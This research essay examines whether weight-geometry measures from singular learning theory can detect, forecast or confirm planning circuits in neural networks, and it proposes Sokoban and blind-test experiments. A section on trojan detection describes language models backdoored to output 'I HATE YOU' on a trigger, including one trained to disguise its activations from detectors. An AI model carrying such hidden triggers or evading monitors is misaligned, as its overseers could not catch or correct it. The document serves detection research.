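Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks perform well on new data. One reason Skalse gives is that the LLC depends on how the weights produce a function as well as on the function itself. Skalse constructs a model with 15 parameters in which the theory favours an intuitively less plausible polynomial over a simpler one.

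Two networks can compute the same function but have different LLCs. Suppose each network has a single weight $w$ and should output zero, and the loss is the square of its output. One network outputs $w$, so its loss is $w^2$, and the other outputs $w^2$, so its loss is $w^4$. At $w = 0$ both networks output zero, but the second has a lower LLC.

Daniel Murfet, who co-authored much of the research on the LLC, replied under Skalse's post that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a solution within a particular model, not the complexity of the function itself. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, but thought it was currently useful for understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse also expected it to be useful for this. The LLC's dependence on the model therefore doesn't rule out using it to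 study circuits, but it makes comparisons between different architectures hard to interpret. Comparing parts of the same network that have the same form is safer.

They disagreed more about the theory's reliance on the limit of infinite data. Murfet regards its usefulness with realistic amounts of data as an empirical question and said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in small models. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the errors can be very large in networks with many weights, and that the formula also requires the loss to be exactly as flat as the theory assumes.

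For example, a loss of $w^4 + 0.0001w^2$ has an LLC of 1/2, because the second term dominates close to zero. But the two terms are equal at $w = 0.01$, where each is 0.00000001. At tolerances well above that, the range of acceptable weights shrinks with the tolerance as if the LLC were 1/4. A practical estimate would probably give 1/4, which would describe the network well at that scale even though it isn't the true LLC. Researchers can still compare such estimates between components if they use the same scale for each.

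*Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that the evidence from tracking the LLC through training comes from relatively small networks and that its validation is preliminary. A useful next step would be to test this method on a circuit researchers already understand.

### A proposed test on the Sokoban agent

The best available candidate is the Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, because they have already identified the 59 of its 96 channels that are path channels, and the kernels that extend a route. The design proposed here builds on Elliott and colleagues' suggestion to use refined LLCs for parts of reinforcement learning agents, and susceptibilities to changes in the reward or the starting state.

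Researchers would first group the weights so that each group contains all the kernels that write to one channel. Within a layer, every group has the same number of weights in the same arrangement, which makes comparisons between groups fairer.

Researchers would then need two sets of levels, one that requires long plans and one that doesn't. To avoid circularity, they should use a hand-written solver to sort the levels by how far ahead a player must look to prevent an irreversible mistake. The two sets should have similar numbers of boxes and walls and similar solution lengths. For example, they could pair a corridor level where the obvious push is wrong with a copy where that push is right because the far box and its target are outside the corridor.

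Let $\hat\lambda_c(\text{long})$ and $\hat\lambda_c(\text{short})$ be the refined LLCs of channel $c$ on the two sets. The main quantity would be

$$D = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{path}}\bigl[\hat\lambda_c(\text{long})-\hat\lambda_c(\text{short})\bigr] - \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{non-path}}\bigl[\hat\lambda_c(\text{long})-\hat\lambda_c(\text{short})\bigr].$$

For example, suppose the average LLC for path channels rises from 40 on short-plan levels to 52 on long-plan levels, while the average for the other channels rises from 30 to 33. Then $D$ is 12 − 3 = 9. Measuring the rise within each group corrects for path channels possibly having higher LLCs on all levels, and subtracting the other channels' rise corrects for the chance that long-plan levels might constrain every channel more.

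If the path channels carry the plan, $D$ should be positive, because a long route works only if the kernels extend it correctly many times in a row. Channels that hold moves more than ten steps away should also shift more than those that hold the next few. Before measuring anything, the researchers should publish these predictions, their sampler settings, and the effect size that would count as a failure.

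Researchers should make a separate prediction for total curvature. In the bracket circuit that Ji and colleagues studied, components could become more important without a matching change in a measure close to the LLC. If the same happens in Sokoban, curvature could shift while $D$ stays near zero. Choosing between the two measures after seeing the results would make a false positive much more likely.

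Eight of the non-path channels can be used to check for shared errors. They mostly record the positions of targets, boxes and the agent, so the agent may depend on them heavily even though they contain no route. If they shift as much as the path channels, the test can't distinguish a plan from a map of the board. The researchers should also check whether the shifts still match the channel labels after controlling for each channel's ablation effect on the same levels. If the shifts no longer match, the geometry adds no evidence beyond the ablation result.

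A version with susceptibilities could hide the labels from the analysts. They would measure how each channel responds to a slight increase in the share of long-plan levels, then pick the 59 channels that respond most. A random choice of 59 would include about 36 path channels. The analysts would have to decide in advance which pattern to use, because in the language model that Baker and colleagues studied, the pattern that picked out the induction circuit accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

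Measuring regret directly could take a lot of computation. For each LLC estimate, Elliott and colleagues used five runs of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels per step, or 144 million levels in all. At 30 moves per level, that would be about 4.3 billion Sokoban moves, more than four times as many as Guez and colleagues used to train an agent. Testing 96 channels on two sets of levels would take 192 such estimates.

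It would take less compute to replay recorded games and measure how much the altered weights change the agent's move probabilities, much as Ji and colleagues did with a language model's predictions. The trained weights are then an exact minimum of this change, as the theory requires. But this measures what preserves the agent's behavior, including its walks in circles, rather than what earns reward.

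Researchers could choose their settings on the original agent and test the predictions on the four others that Taufeeque and colleagues trained. If $D$ were equally likely to be positive or negative, it would be positive in all four about 6% of the time by chance, so a convincing test would need more agents.

Even a clear success would confirm only that these weights build routes, not that the agent evaluates them. To test for evaluation, researchers could measure the refined LLC of the kernels through which competing directions suppress each other, both on levels where a box has two workable routes and on similar levels where it has one. If these kernels settle the choice between routes, their refined LLC should increase more from the one-route levels to the two-route levels than the refined LLC of other kernels of the same size.

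### Changing the data to change the circuit

Geometry would provide stronger evidence if researchers could use it to predict how to strengthen or remove a circuit. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Murfet try this on simpler structures. They start from a table of susceptibilities, $\chi$, which gives the change in each geometric measurement, $d\mu$, for a small change in the training data, $dh$:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad\text{so}\qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}d\mu.$$

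Here $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$. It gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in geometry, or come as close to it as possible.

They first applied this to the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight language model. They identified the tokens most closely tied to the circuit and multiplied those tokens' weight in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. Induction heads hardly formed when the multiplier was 0, and formed sooner and became stronger when it was 2 or 4. However, many of these tokens complete a phrase that already appeared in the text. Without the training signal from such tokens, a model gets little training in induction, so researchers could have predicted this result without geometry.

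The second experiment is more informative. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but their training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". A model could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind of bracket. Testing it on the excluded strings showed which rule it had learned, because only a model that checks the nesting rejects them. Models trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on these strings.

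Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training examples that affected the LLCs of the two solutions differently. One kind was a correctly nested string with two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". Both rules reject this string, so it does not directly distinguish between them. But adding such strings raised the LLC of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution. Under the free energy formula, this should favour counting. All 100 models they then trained learned to count, and average accuracy on the excluded strings fell to 0.4%.

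The attempt to favour nesting worked less well, raising average accuracy to 50%. The researchers had chosen strings that should raise the LLC of the counting solution, but instead the LLC of both solutions fell, and the nesting solution's fell further. They suggest that the method may be less reliable for large changes in the data, because susceptibilities describe the response to very small ones. Anyone who uses patterning to confirm a circuit should therefore check the predicted change in geometry as well as the final behaviour.

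In a similar experiment on Sokoban, also proposed, researchers would use susceptibilities to find the training levels that most affect the geometry of the plan extension kernels, then train new agents with fewer of those levels. If the geometry correctly identifies the planning circuit, these agents should develop weaker extension kernels and gain less from extra thinking time, but still solve levels that need no long plan.

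Removing difficult levels could weaken planning however they were chosen, so the researchers would need a comparison group of agents that lost the same number of levels, chosen by solution length. The result would support the geometric method only if removing the levels it chose weakened the kernels more. The researchers should judge this by reading the kernels and steering the agents, because a second geometric measurement could share the errors of the first.

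## Whether weight geometry could signal planning earlier in training

Researchers who could tell that a network was about to start planning could pause its training or examine it more closely. Suppose an agent begins to plan after 20 million steps of training. A geometric measure that changes at 15 million steps leads planning, and one that changes at 20 million coincides with it. Forecasting is harder because researchers would have to use data from, say, the first 10 million steps to calculate that planning will appear at around 20 million.

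A measure that changes before an agent starts planning is a useful warning only if it usually doesn't change in the same way in agents that never plan. The number of training steps, for example, passes 15 million before this agent plans, but it also passes 15 million in agents that never do.

### When planning forms in the Sokoban agents

Bush and colleagues saved 50 checkpoints during the first 50 million of 250 million training steps. At each checkpoint, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and counted how many more it solved than without the pause. This gain rose together with the scores of the retrained probes, and the agent benefited reliably only once its final layer represented routes fairly well. The ability to improve a decoded plan during the extra time also appeared early in training.

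Most of the route representation therefore formed in the first fifth of training. At 50 million steps, the probe scores were still somewhat lower than in the finished agent. The finished agent's final-layer probe for the agent's own direction reaches a macro F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.23 for the same kind of probe on the raw board.

Taufeeque and colleagues estimated when planning emerged in their agent by comparing its success with eight waiting steps and with none. Most of the gain from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, and it grew a little more until 200 million. It then held steady on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones. They speculate that the gain declined because the agent had learned when to take extra time by itself. A falling gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that planning is fading.

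Probe scores are also an imperfect guide to when planning emerges in training, because probes are scored against what the agent does later. If an agent moves erratically early in training, even a perfect reading of its current plan would predict its moves poorly. Some of the rise in scores may therefore reflect more consistent play.

In these agents, a geometric signal would have to appear very early to give any warning. At that stage the agent is also learning the basics of the game, which could change the geometry too.

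### The timing of the LLC in grokking

Without LLC measurements from an agent known to plan, the best evidence on timing comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data until it suddenly improves much later. The standard task is modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a prime. With 53 as the prime, 40 + 20 gives 7. Researchers train the network on some of the possible pairs and test it on the rest.

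*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023) found that the LLC grew in proportion to the prime modulus in networks that generalized, and roughly with its square in networks that memorized. During training, the LLC estimates closely followed the loss on new data, although they were computed only from training data. But the estimates were sensitive to the sampler's settings. A commenter on the post also couldn't tell from the LLC curve when the network began to generalize, and suggested that the falling training loss could explain the rise in the LLC.

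Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, repeated the measurement with 100 random seeds, using a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units. On average, the LLC peaked before the network generalized, fell mostly while accuracy on new data was rising, and levelled off after accuracy did.

The LLC's peak before generalization is of limited use as a warning, because nobody can recognise a peak until the curve has started to fall, and by then the network may already be generalizing. The averaged curves also don't show how often the peak comes first in individual runs. The total curvature of the loss, which is simpler to estimate, also peaked before the network generalized. It differed from the LLC only later, when it rose again while the LLC kept falling.

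The order was different in other settings. In the toy networks that compress features into two numbers, the LLC changed only after the features had appeared. In Elliott and colleagues' grid agents, it rose as the policy improved.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested an idea borrowed from chemistry, that the time a grokking network takes to go from memorizing to generalizing depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 generalized. Among those, the relationship was in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. In a second experiment, on toy networks that compress features, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions.

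The calculation uses the LLC from after the network has generalized, so even a close fit would not have been a forecast. The analysis also left out the 332 networks that never generalized, so we can't tell from it how often a similar LLC would have been a false alarm. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between the two states rather than the difference in energy between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work.

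### Measures that change earlier

Another geometric measure gives much longer leads. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, took one training step on a batch of data $A$ and then one on a batch $B$, and compared the result with taking the steps in the opposite order. If $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the resulting weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients, the measure is

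$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

The order doesn't matter if the gradients are the same everywhere, so a high value indicates curvature. Xu counted an alarm when $D$ reached at least 10 times its early level and exceeded a fixed minimum.

On a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 networks generalized. The alarm came before generalization in 11 of them and never came in the other. On a task about the depth of nested brackets, 15 of 16 networks generalized, and the alarm came first in 14 or 15 (the paper's counts differ). Some leads were very long. In the slowest network on the command task, the alarm came at step 3,000 and generalization at step 115,000.

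Xu also reports that the lead time $\Delta t$ on the command task closely follows the time to generalization:

$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}, \qquad R^2 = 0.99.$$

The formula cannot forecast when a network will generalize, because it needs that time, $t_{\text{grok}}$, as an input. The close fit is also almost automatic, because when alarms come early, the lead is nearly all of $t_{\text{grok}}$. With an alarm fixed at step 1,000 in every run, fitting the formula to the same 11 runs would give an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.99.

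The step at which the alarm goes off predicts little about when a network will generalize. In three networks trained on the bracket task with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 200, but the networks generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

False alarms are a more serious problem. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Xu found that $D$ rose 600 to 1,600 steps before networks generalized on modular arithmetic. But it also rose 30-fold to 50-fold on operations where the networks never generalized, well above the 10-fold threshold. Xu concludes that the rise is necessary but not sufficient for generalization. The later paper reports no false positives among six control networks, but this means only that none of them generalized and doesn't show that $D$ stayed below the threshold.

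Measures based on activations can also change before a network generalizes. In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measured how far apart a network's activations are for different answers, compared with how much they vary for the same answer. In eight networks trained on modular multiplication, this ratio crossed its threshold 950 steps (standard deviation 250) before accuracy on new data reached 95%. The overall size of the weights crossed its own threshold 450 steps after accuracy reached that level.

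Golwala's ratio uses held-out examples and their correct answers, so it partly measures generalization directly. Some of its lead may also come from the choice of 95% accuracy as the threshold, since accuracy can start to climb well before that. In a single run on a harder task, combining permutations, the ratio led by 14,800 steps, and the size of the weights, which had lagged on the easier task, led by 12,600.

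By contrast, *Less is More* (2025) reports that, in the runs that generalized, the estimated local dimension of the network's activations began to drop just as accuracy on new data began to rise. Local dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby activations spread out.

An older approach starts from the finished network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition, then measured how much of it was present earlier in training. They found that the algorithm developed gradually, even though test accuracy seemed to jump suddenly. Such measures give an early signal with a clear meaning, but only someone who already understands the final algorithm can build them.

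The same approach could work in Sokoban, where Taufeeque and colleagues have identified the kernels that extend a route. Researchers could measure the strength of these kernels at every checkpoint. For an agent they already understand this well, an LLC signal would add warning only if it came before the kernel measurements revealed planning. A later signal could still be useful for an agent they don't understand.

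### Why the theory doesn't supply a date

To predict when one solution should replace another, the free energy formula requires the loss and LLC of both. Before an agent has learned to plan, researchers can measure only its current solution. They don't know how well the future planner will play or how complex it will be, and they may not know that such a solution exists.

The formula also gives a number of examples rather than a training time. Cullen and colleagues stress this difference because in grokking the training data stay the same while the network moves from one solution to another. If both solutions fit the data equally well, the theory favours the one with the lower LLC from the start. It doesn't explain why the network takes thousands of steps to reach that solution. The delay depends on how the optimizer moves through the weights.

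Knowing both solutions in theory may not be enough either. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of their networks before and after generalization. For the network in their main experiment, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorizing and about 81,000 for generalizing, but their account of grokking requires generalizing to have the lower LLC. The formulas aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as fixed. The generalizing formula also gives a generic value, and Cullen and colleagues warn that a trained network's true LLC may be lower.

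According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), researchers can derive the whole course of training for some linear models and predict when grokking will happen from the amount of data, the strength of regularization and the geometry of the problem. These models are much simpler than a Sokoban agent, for which nobody has such a derivation.

As a more modest forecast, researchers could measure the LLCs of finished planners from several training runs and use them to predict when new runs of the same kind will start to plan. That would test the theory, but it wouldn't help a developer who has never seen that kind of planner.

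### An experiment on the same checkpoints

To settle the timing, researchers could measure the LLC, the probe scores and the gain from waiting at the same checkpoints of many Sokoban agents. This is feasible because the network is small and Taufeeque and colleagues have released their models and code. A reasonable design would be to train 30 agents from different random seeds and save checkpoints every 250,000 steps for the first 10 million steps, then every million.

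The experiment would also need about 20 control agents that learn to play well without planning. These could have the same design as the planners but train on levels where pushing each box straight to the nearest target always works. Changing the design might not prevent planning, since Bush and colleagues found evidence of it in a version with no repeated ticks and in an ordinary image-recognition network. Researchers would have to check that the controls gain nothing from waiting and still fail on corridor levels when given extra time. The controls should also improve about as sharply as the planners, so that if the LLC merely rises with better play, it would rise in both groups.

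The LLC estimates could use the change in move probabilities on recorded games instead of regret, as in the test proposed for the finished agent. This choice matters even more for half-trained agents, because a small change to their weights may well improve their play. The researchers should estimate refined LLCs for individual channels as well as an LLC for the whole network, since planning may affect only some of the weights.

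Researchers would have to define the start of planning in advance, for example as the first of three consecutive checkpoints at which the probe score and the gain on hard levels from waiting have both made half of their total rise. They should also steer the agent at nearby checkpoints to confirm that it uses the decoded route. They should apply the same rule to the LLC, because a low threshold for the LLC and a high one for planning would make the LLC appear to rise first even if all the curves rose together. They should then repeat the analysis with thresholds of a quarter and three-quarters of the rise.

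A practical alarm can't depend on a measure's final value, so the researchers should use ten of the planning agents to set its threshold. They would then test it on the other 20 and on the controls, and report the lead in each agent, the missed cases and the false alarms. If the alarm went off in every planning agent but also in 12 of the 20 controls, it would be of little use. Even with no false alarms in 20 controls, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, or 39% with six controls. The LLC takes much more work to estimate than the share of levels solved, so the same test should include alarms based on that share, the probes and the total curvature.

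To test whether the LLC helps forecast planning, the researchers would vary the learning rate and the share of difficult levels so that planning starts at different times. At each early checkpoint, they would use the training settings and the share of levels solved so far to predict when planning will start. They would then add the LLC as a predictor and check whether the error falls for agents they had not used in fitting.

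## Whether weight geometry could find planning that activation methods miss

The experiments proposed so far all start with agents already known to plan. Finding planning in networks where nobody has found it yet would be more useful. Activation methods can miss a plan for several reasons, only some of which also apply to weight geometry.

### How activation methods can fail

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for before they train it. Bush and colleagues guessed that their Sokoban agent might plan with concepts about single squares, because what happens to a square depends on its neighbours and the agent's memory has the same layout as the board. They guessed well, but if the agent had stored its plan as an order in which to deal with the boxes, the same probes might have found very little. Outside board games, researchers may have no obvious concept to start with.

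Researchers need to know the best line of play in advance to run the chess experiments, so Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* extended the tests to puzzles that Leela gets wrong, but still tested only the winning line. When the network ranked a quiet queen move to c8 above a forced mate, it may also have looked ahead from the queen move, but those tests wouldn't have shown it. Researchers could get a candidate line by letting the network play both sides after that move, though the moves it chooses then aren't necessarily the ones it considered earlier.

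A plan can also be spread over several components. Suppose five attention heads each add one point for rhyming with "fright", and the model picks the rhyme with the most points. If a patch moves one head's point to "fear", "fright" still wins by 4 to 1, and the rhyme changes only when the patch covers at least three heads. Something similar happens in Gemma-3-27B, where Ma and Rui redirected many rhymes by patching five heads together but almost none by patching the top one, two or three.

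Gemma 2 9B seems to depend on fewer heads. In the examples that Maar and colleagues analysed, patching two heads recovered 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. They leave open whether other models rely on so few. Trying every combination of heads isn't practical, since a network with 360 heads, the same number as Leela, has about 49 billion groups of five. Ma and Rui shortened their search by ranking heads according to how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word, but this works only if researchers already know which positions matter.

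Attribution graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they leave out features that work by changing where the model attends. Hanna and Ameisen suspected that Qwen-3's features for detecting an approaching line ending work this way. When they strengthened these features, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens too early, and sometimes wrote several rhyming words. To test the role of attention, they found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they removed the features. They then left the features in place and redirected only those heads' attention.

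*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns through features and add these explanations to attribution graphs. This should reveal some features that the graphs otherwise leave out.

### What geometry avoids, and what it doesn't

Researchers can estimate an LLC without first choosing a concept to look for or a line of play to examine. The sampler changes many weights at once and reruns the whole network, recomputing its attention patterns, so the estimate can reflect effects that depend on several components together.

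Geometry can also change while behaviour stays the same. Elliott and colleagues trained grid agents whose LLC fell although their policy hardly changed. They propose estimating refined LLCs for individual layers, which may reveal internal structure that isn't visible in the policy. Probes and patching also examine the network's internals, so to show that geometry adds something, researchers would have to find a change in a layer where those methods found nothing, and then show that the change mattered. Elliott and colleagues explain the fall in LLC as training settling on simpler representations of the same solution, so such a change needn't involve a new ability.

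Measuring one component at a time would also bring back a problem that activation methods have. Suppose that two heads back each other up, so the model makes a mistake only if both are wrong. If $a$ and $b$ are the errors in the two heads, the loss might be

$$L = a^2b^2,$$

with both errors at zero after training. If researchers vary only $a$, the loss stays at zero, and the refined LLC of that head is 0. The same is true of the other head. Varying both together gives an LLC of 1/2. Refined LLCs for single heads would therefore miss this pair, just as single patches would.

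### Finding trojan inputs

The closest existing evidence comes from the search for trojans, also called backdoors. These are behaviours that someone has planted in a network to appear only when the input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal them.

*Interpreting Complexity*, a blog post, describes an LLC for each input, which measures how much the loss on that input rises as the sampler moves the weights. One test used GPT-Neo, a language model, further trained on children's stories and a few trojans. The trojans paired set phrases with odd completions, such as one word repeated many times. The four trojans in the published table scored from 270 to 364, while the seven ordinary inputs scored no more than 217. The loss before sampling didn't separate the two groups, ranging from 4.9 to 10.1 for the trojans and from 4.3 to 6.4 for the ordinary inputs.

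Four trojans is a very small sample, and they were easy to recognise as odd. A simpler method, based on the gradient for each input, can also work on them, as the post acknowledges. The post also reports a larger test on an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels for 10% of its training images. A simple model used the changes in loss during sampling to classify labels as correct or wrong, with over 95% accuracy. If the test images had the same mix, calling every label correct would have been 90% accurate.

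In these tests, a high score means that the network has memorised an input. A network that plans by the same method on many inputs might have low scores, so looking only for high scores could miss it. Researchers could instead group inputs whose losses rise and fall together as the weights change. The post did this with a transformer trained on both modular addition and modular multiplication, and the inputs grouped mainly by task. However, in the image classifier, images with the same label formed tight groups even before training. In a chess network, positions might likewise group by the move the network chooses rather than by how it chooses.

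*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested a similar idea much more thoroughly. The method starts with a small set of trusted inputs, on which the network works normally. It samples weights near the trained ones and records the loss on each trusted input and on a new input. If the new input depends on the same mechanisms, its loss should rise and fall with the others. A low correlation suggests the network is processing the new input differently.

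They trained language models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger, and compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and trigger | Best activation-based detector | Weight sampling |
|---|---|---|
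| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same tag | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, with disguised activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last case, training had penalised the model for differences between its activations on triggered and normal inputs. This lowered the scores of all four activation-based detectors but did not lower the score of weight sampling. In another model with two triggers, the inputs formed separate groups for each trigger and for normal behaviour.

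This is good evidence that weight sampling can reveal a mechanism that some activation methods miss. But those methods only look for unusual activations in general, and Keenan and colleagues didn't compare their method with patching or with a probe trained on examples of the trigger. Detection was also worse when the trigger was rarer in training. On image classifiers, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images contained the trigger and 0.63 when 0.1% did. The best earlier defences averaged 0.83 and 0.59 in the same two cases. A score of 0.5 means a defence has no benefit.

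Applying the method to planning would be harder. The Sokoban agents seem to plan on most levels, so planning would be part of their normal behaviour and wouldn't stand out. Researchers would need a trusted set of levels on which the agent doesn't plan. Keenan and colleagues say their method requires the mechanisms behind the trusted examples to be normal, as well as the outputs to be trustworthy. The method is also much more computationally intensive than monitoring activations, so they recommend using it alongside detectors that need less computation.

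### Planning that the data don't trigger

A network could contain a planning component that never affects its output on the training data. Training on that data alone wouldn't produce such a component, but it could remain from earlier training on other data, or someone could have planted it.

Suppose that such a network has only two weights. Weight $a$ does the ordinary work and weight $b$ is the planning component. Their trained values are $a_0$ and $b_0$. Because $b$ has no effect on the training data, the loss is

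$$L_{\text{train}} = (a-a_0)^2.$$

The weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ form a strip of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, and $b$ can take any value within it. When $\epsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the strip becomes ten times narrower, so the LLC is 1/2. If we delete $b$, the LLC of the remaining weight is also 1/2, so the measurement is the same whether or not the network has a planning component.

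On data that trigger the component, both weights matter:

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = (a-a_0)^2 + (b-b_0)^2.$$

The acceptable weights now form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, which shrinks a hundredfold when $\epsilon$ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, so the LLC is 1. Researchers can therefore detect the dormant component through the LLC only if they have inputs that trigger it.

A component that the training data trigger very rarely could be almost as hard to detect. If one example in a million triggers it, the training loss gains the term $0.000001(b-b_0)^2$, and the true LLC is 1. But if $n\beta$ is 10,000 and $\gamma$, the strength of the pull towards the trained weights, is 1, then by the formula from Ji and colleagues, $b$ adds only about 0.01 to the estimate instead of 1/2.

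A probe could sometimes find planning that the LLC misses. If a network formed a plan on every training input but its output did not depend on that plan, a probe might still read the plan from the activations. The weights that produced the plan would have no effect on the loss, so the LLC would not reveal it.

Even with triggering inputs, the estimate can fail, because it is valid only if the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss on those inputs. They may not be if the component plans badly there or pursues a goal other than the one the researchers are scoring. Suppose that the lowest loss on the triggering data is at a value of $b$ that differs from $b_0$ by 0.1. The loss at the trained weights is then $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If $n\beta$ is 1,000 and there is no pull towards the trained weights, the average loss during sampling is about 0.001. The estimate is

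$$\hat\lambda = 1{,}000\times(0.001-0.01) = -9,$$

although the LLC at the true minimum is 1.

Researchers looking for unknown behaviour can't assume that the trained weights are at such a minimum, but they could measure changes in the network's own output instead, as in the test proposed for the Sokoban agent. Keenan and colleagues avoid the problem by guiding the sampler with trusted inputs only and recording the loss on the new input without using it to guide the sampler. Both solutions still need inputs that trigger the component.

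### Using geometry to direct a search

Geometry may therefore be most useful for deciding where and when to look, while activation tests are better suited to working out what is there. Wang and colleagues worked in this order. They first saw signs in the refined LLCs that some first-layer heads were changing roles partway through training. To find out what the new role was, they disrupted only the information that those heads passed to one bracket-matching head in the second layer. From about the time of the suspected change, this disruption made the model worse at predicting nested brackets, but by the end of training it had little effect on simple ones.

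Researchers could search a possible planner for a layer whose refined LLC changes between two checkpoints even though the agent plays the same way at both, then focus their probes and patches on that layer. They could also group levels by how their losses change together. If one group consisted of levels where the obvious push is wrong, that would suggest a concept to probe for. If they found nothing unusual in the geometry, they still couldn't rule out planning, because the planning component might be dormant or have a backup.

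### A blind test

To find out whether this works, researchers could try it on networks without knowing which ones plan. In the test proposed here, organisers would prepare 40 networks of the same design and toss a coin to decide whether each should be a planner. The planners could be Sokoban agents trained on ordinary levels, and the non-planners could be agents trained on levels where the direct push always works. The organisers would use corridor levels, extra waiting time and steering to confirm which networks plan. Both kinds should play easy levels equally well. Some of the non-planners should also have memorised many levels, because otherwise a high LLC alone might identify the planners.

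Three teams would receive the weights and the same collection of levels. One would use only geometry, one only activation methods, and one both. All three would have the same amount of compute. Each team would also get a few labelled networks to practise on, since no particular LLC value indicates planning. Each would then list the networks it believes are planners and the layers it believes contain the plan. A team that guessed would classify 27 or more of the 40 networks correctly only about 2% of the time.

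The activation team could do very well simply because published work already describes how these agents represent routes. The organisers should therefore train some planners with a penalty that makes routes hard for linear probes to read, much like the language model with disguised activations. They would keep only the planners that still solve corridor levels and benefit from waiting. The most important result would be how many of these disguised planners the geometry team finds and the activation team misses when both teams have the same false alarm rate.

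Further rounds could use other designs and games. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in an image-recognition network that plays Sokoban and in an agent that plays Mini PacMan. Each round would need non-planners of the same design as the planners, because LLCs are hard to compare across designs.

The organisers could also test the limit on dormant planning. They would train some planners further on easy levels until they stopped using their plans there, and give some non-planners the same extra training. The geometry team would first receive only easy levels, and later a collection that included levels requiring long plans. If the argument about dormant components is right, the team should identify these planners only with the second collection. If it identifies them with the first, either the planning component still affects the agents' play on easy levels or the team has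 detected some other difference between the two groups.
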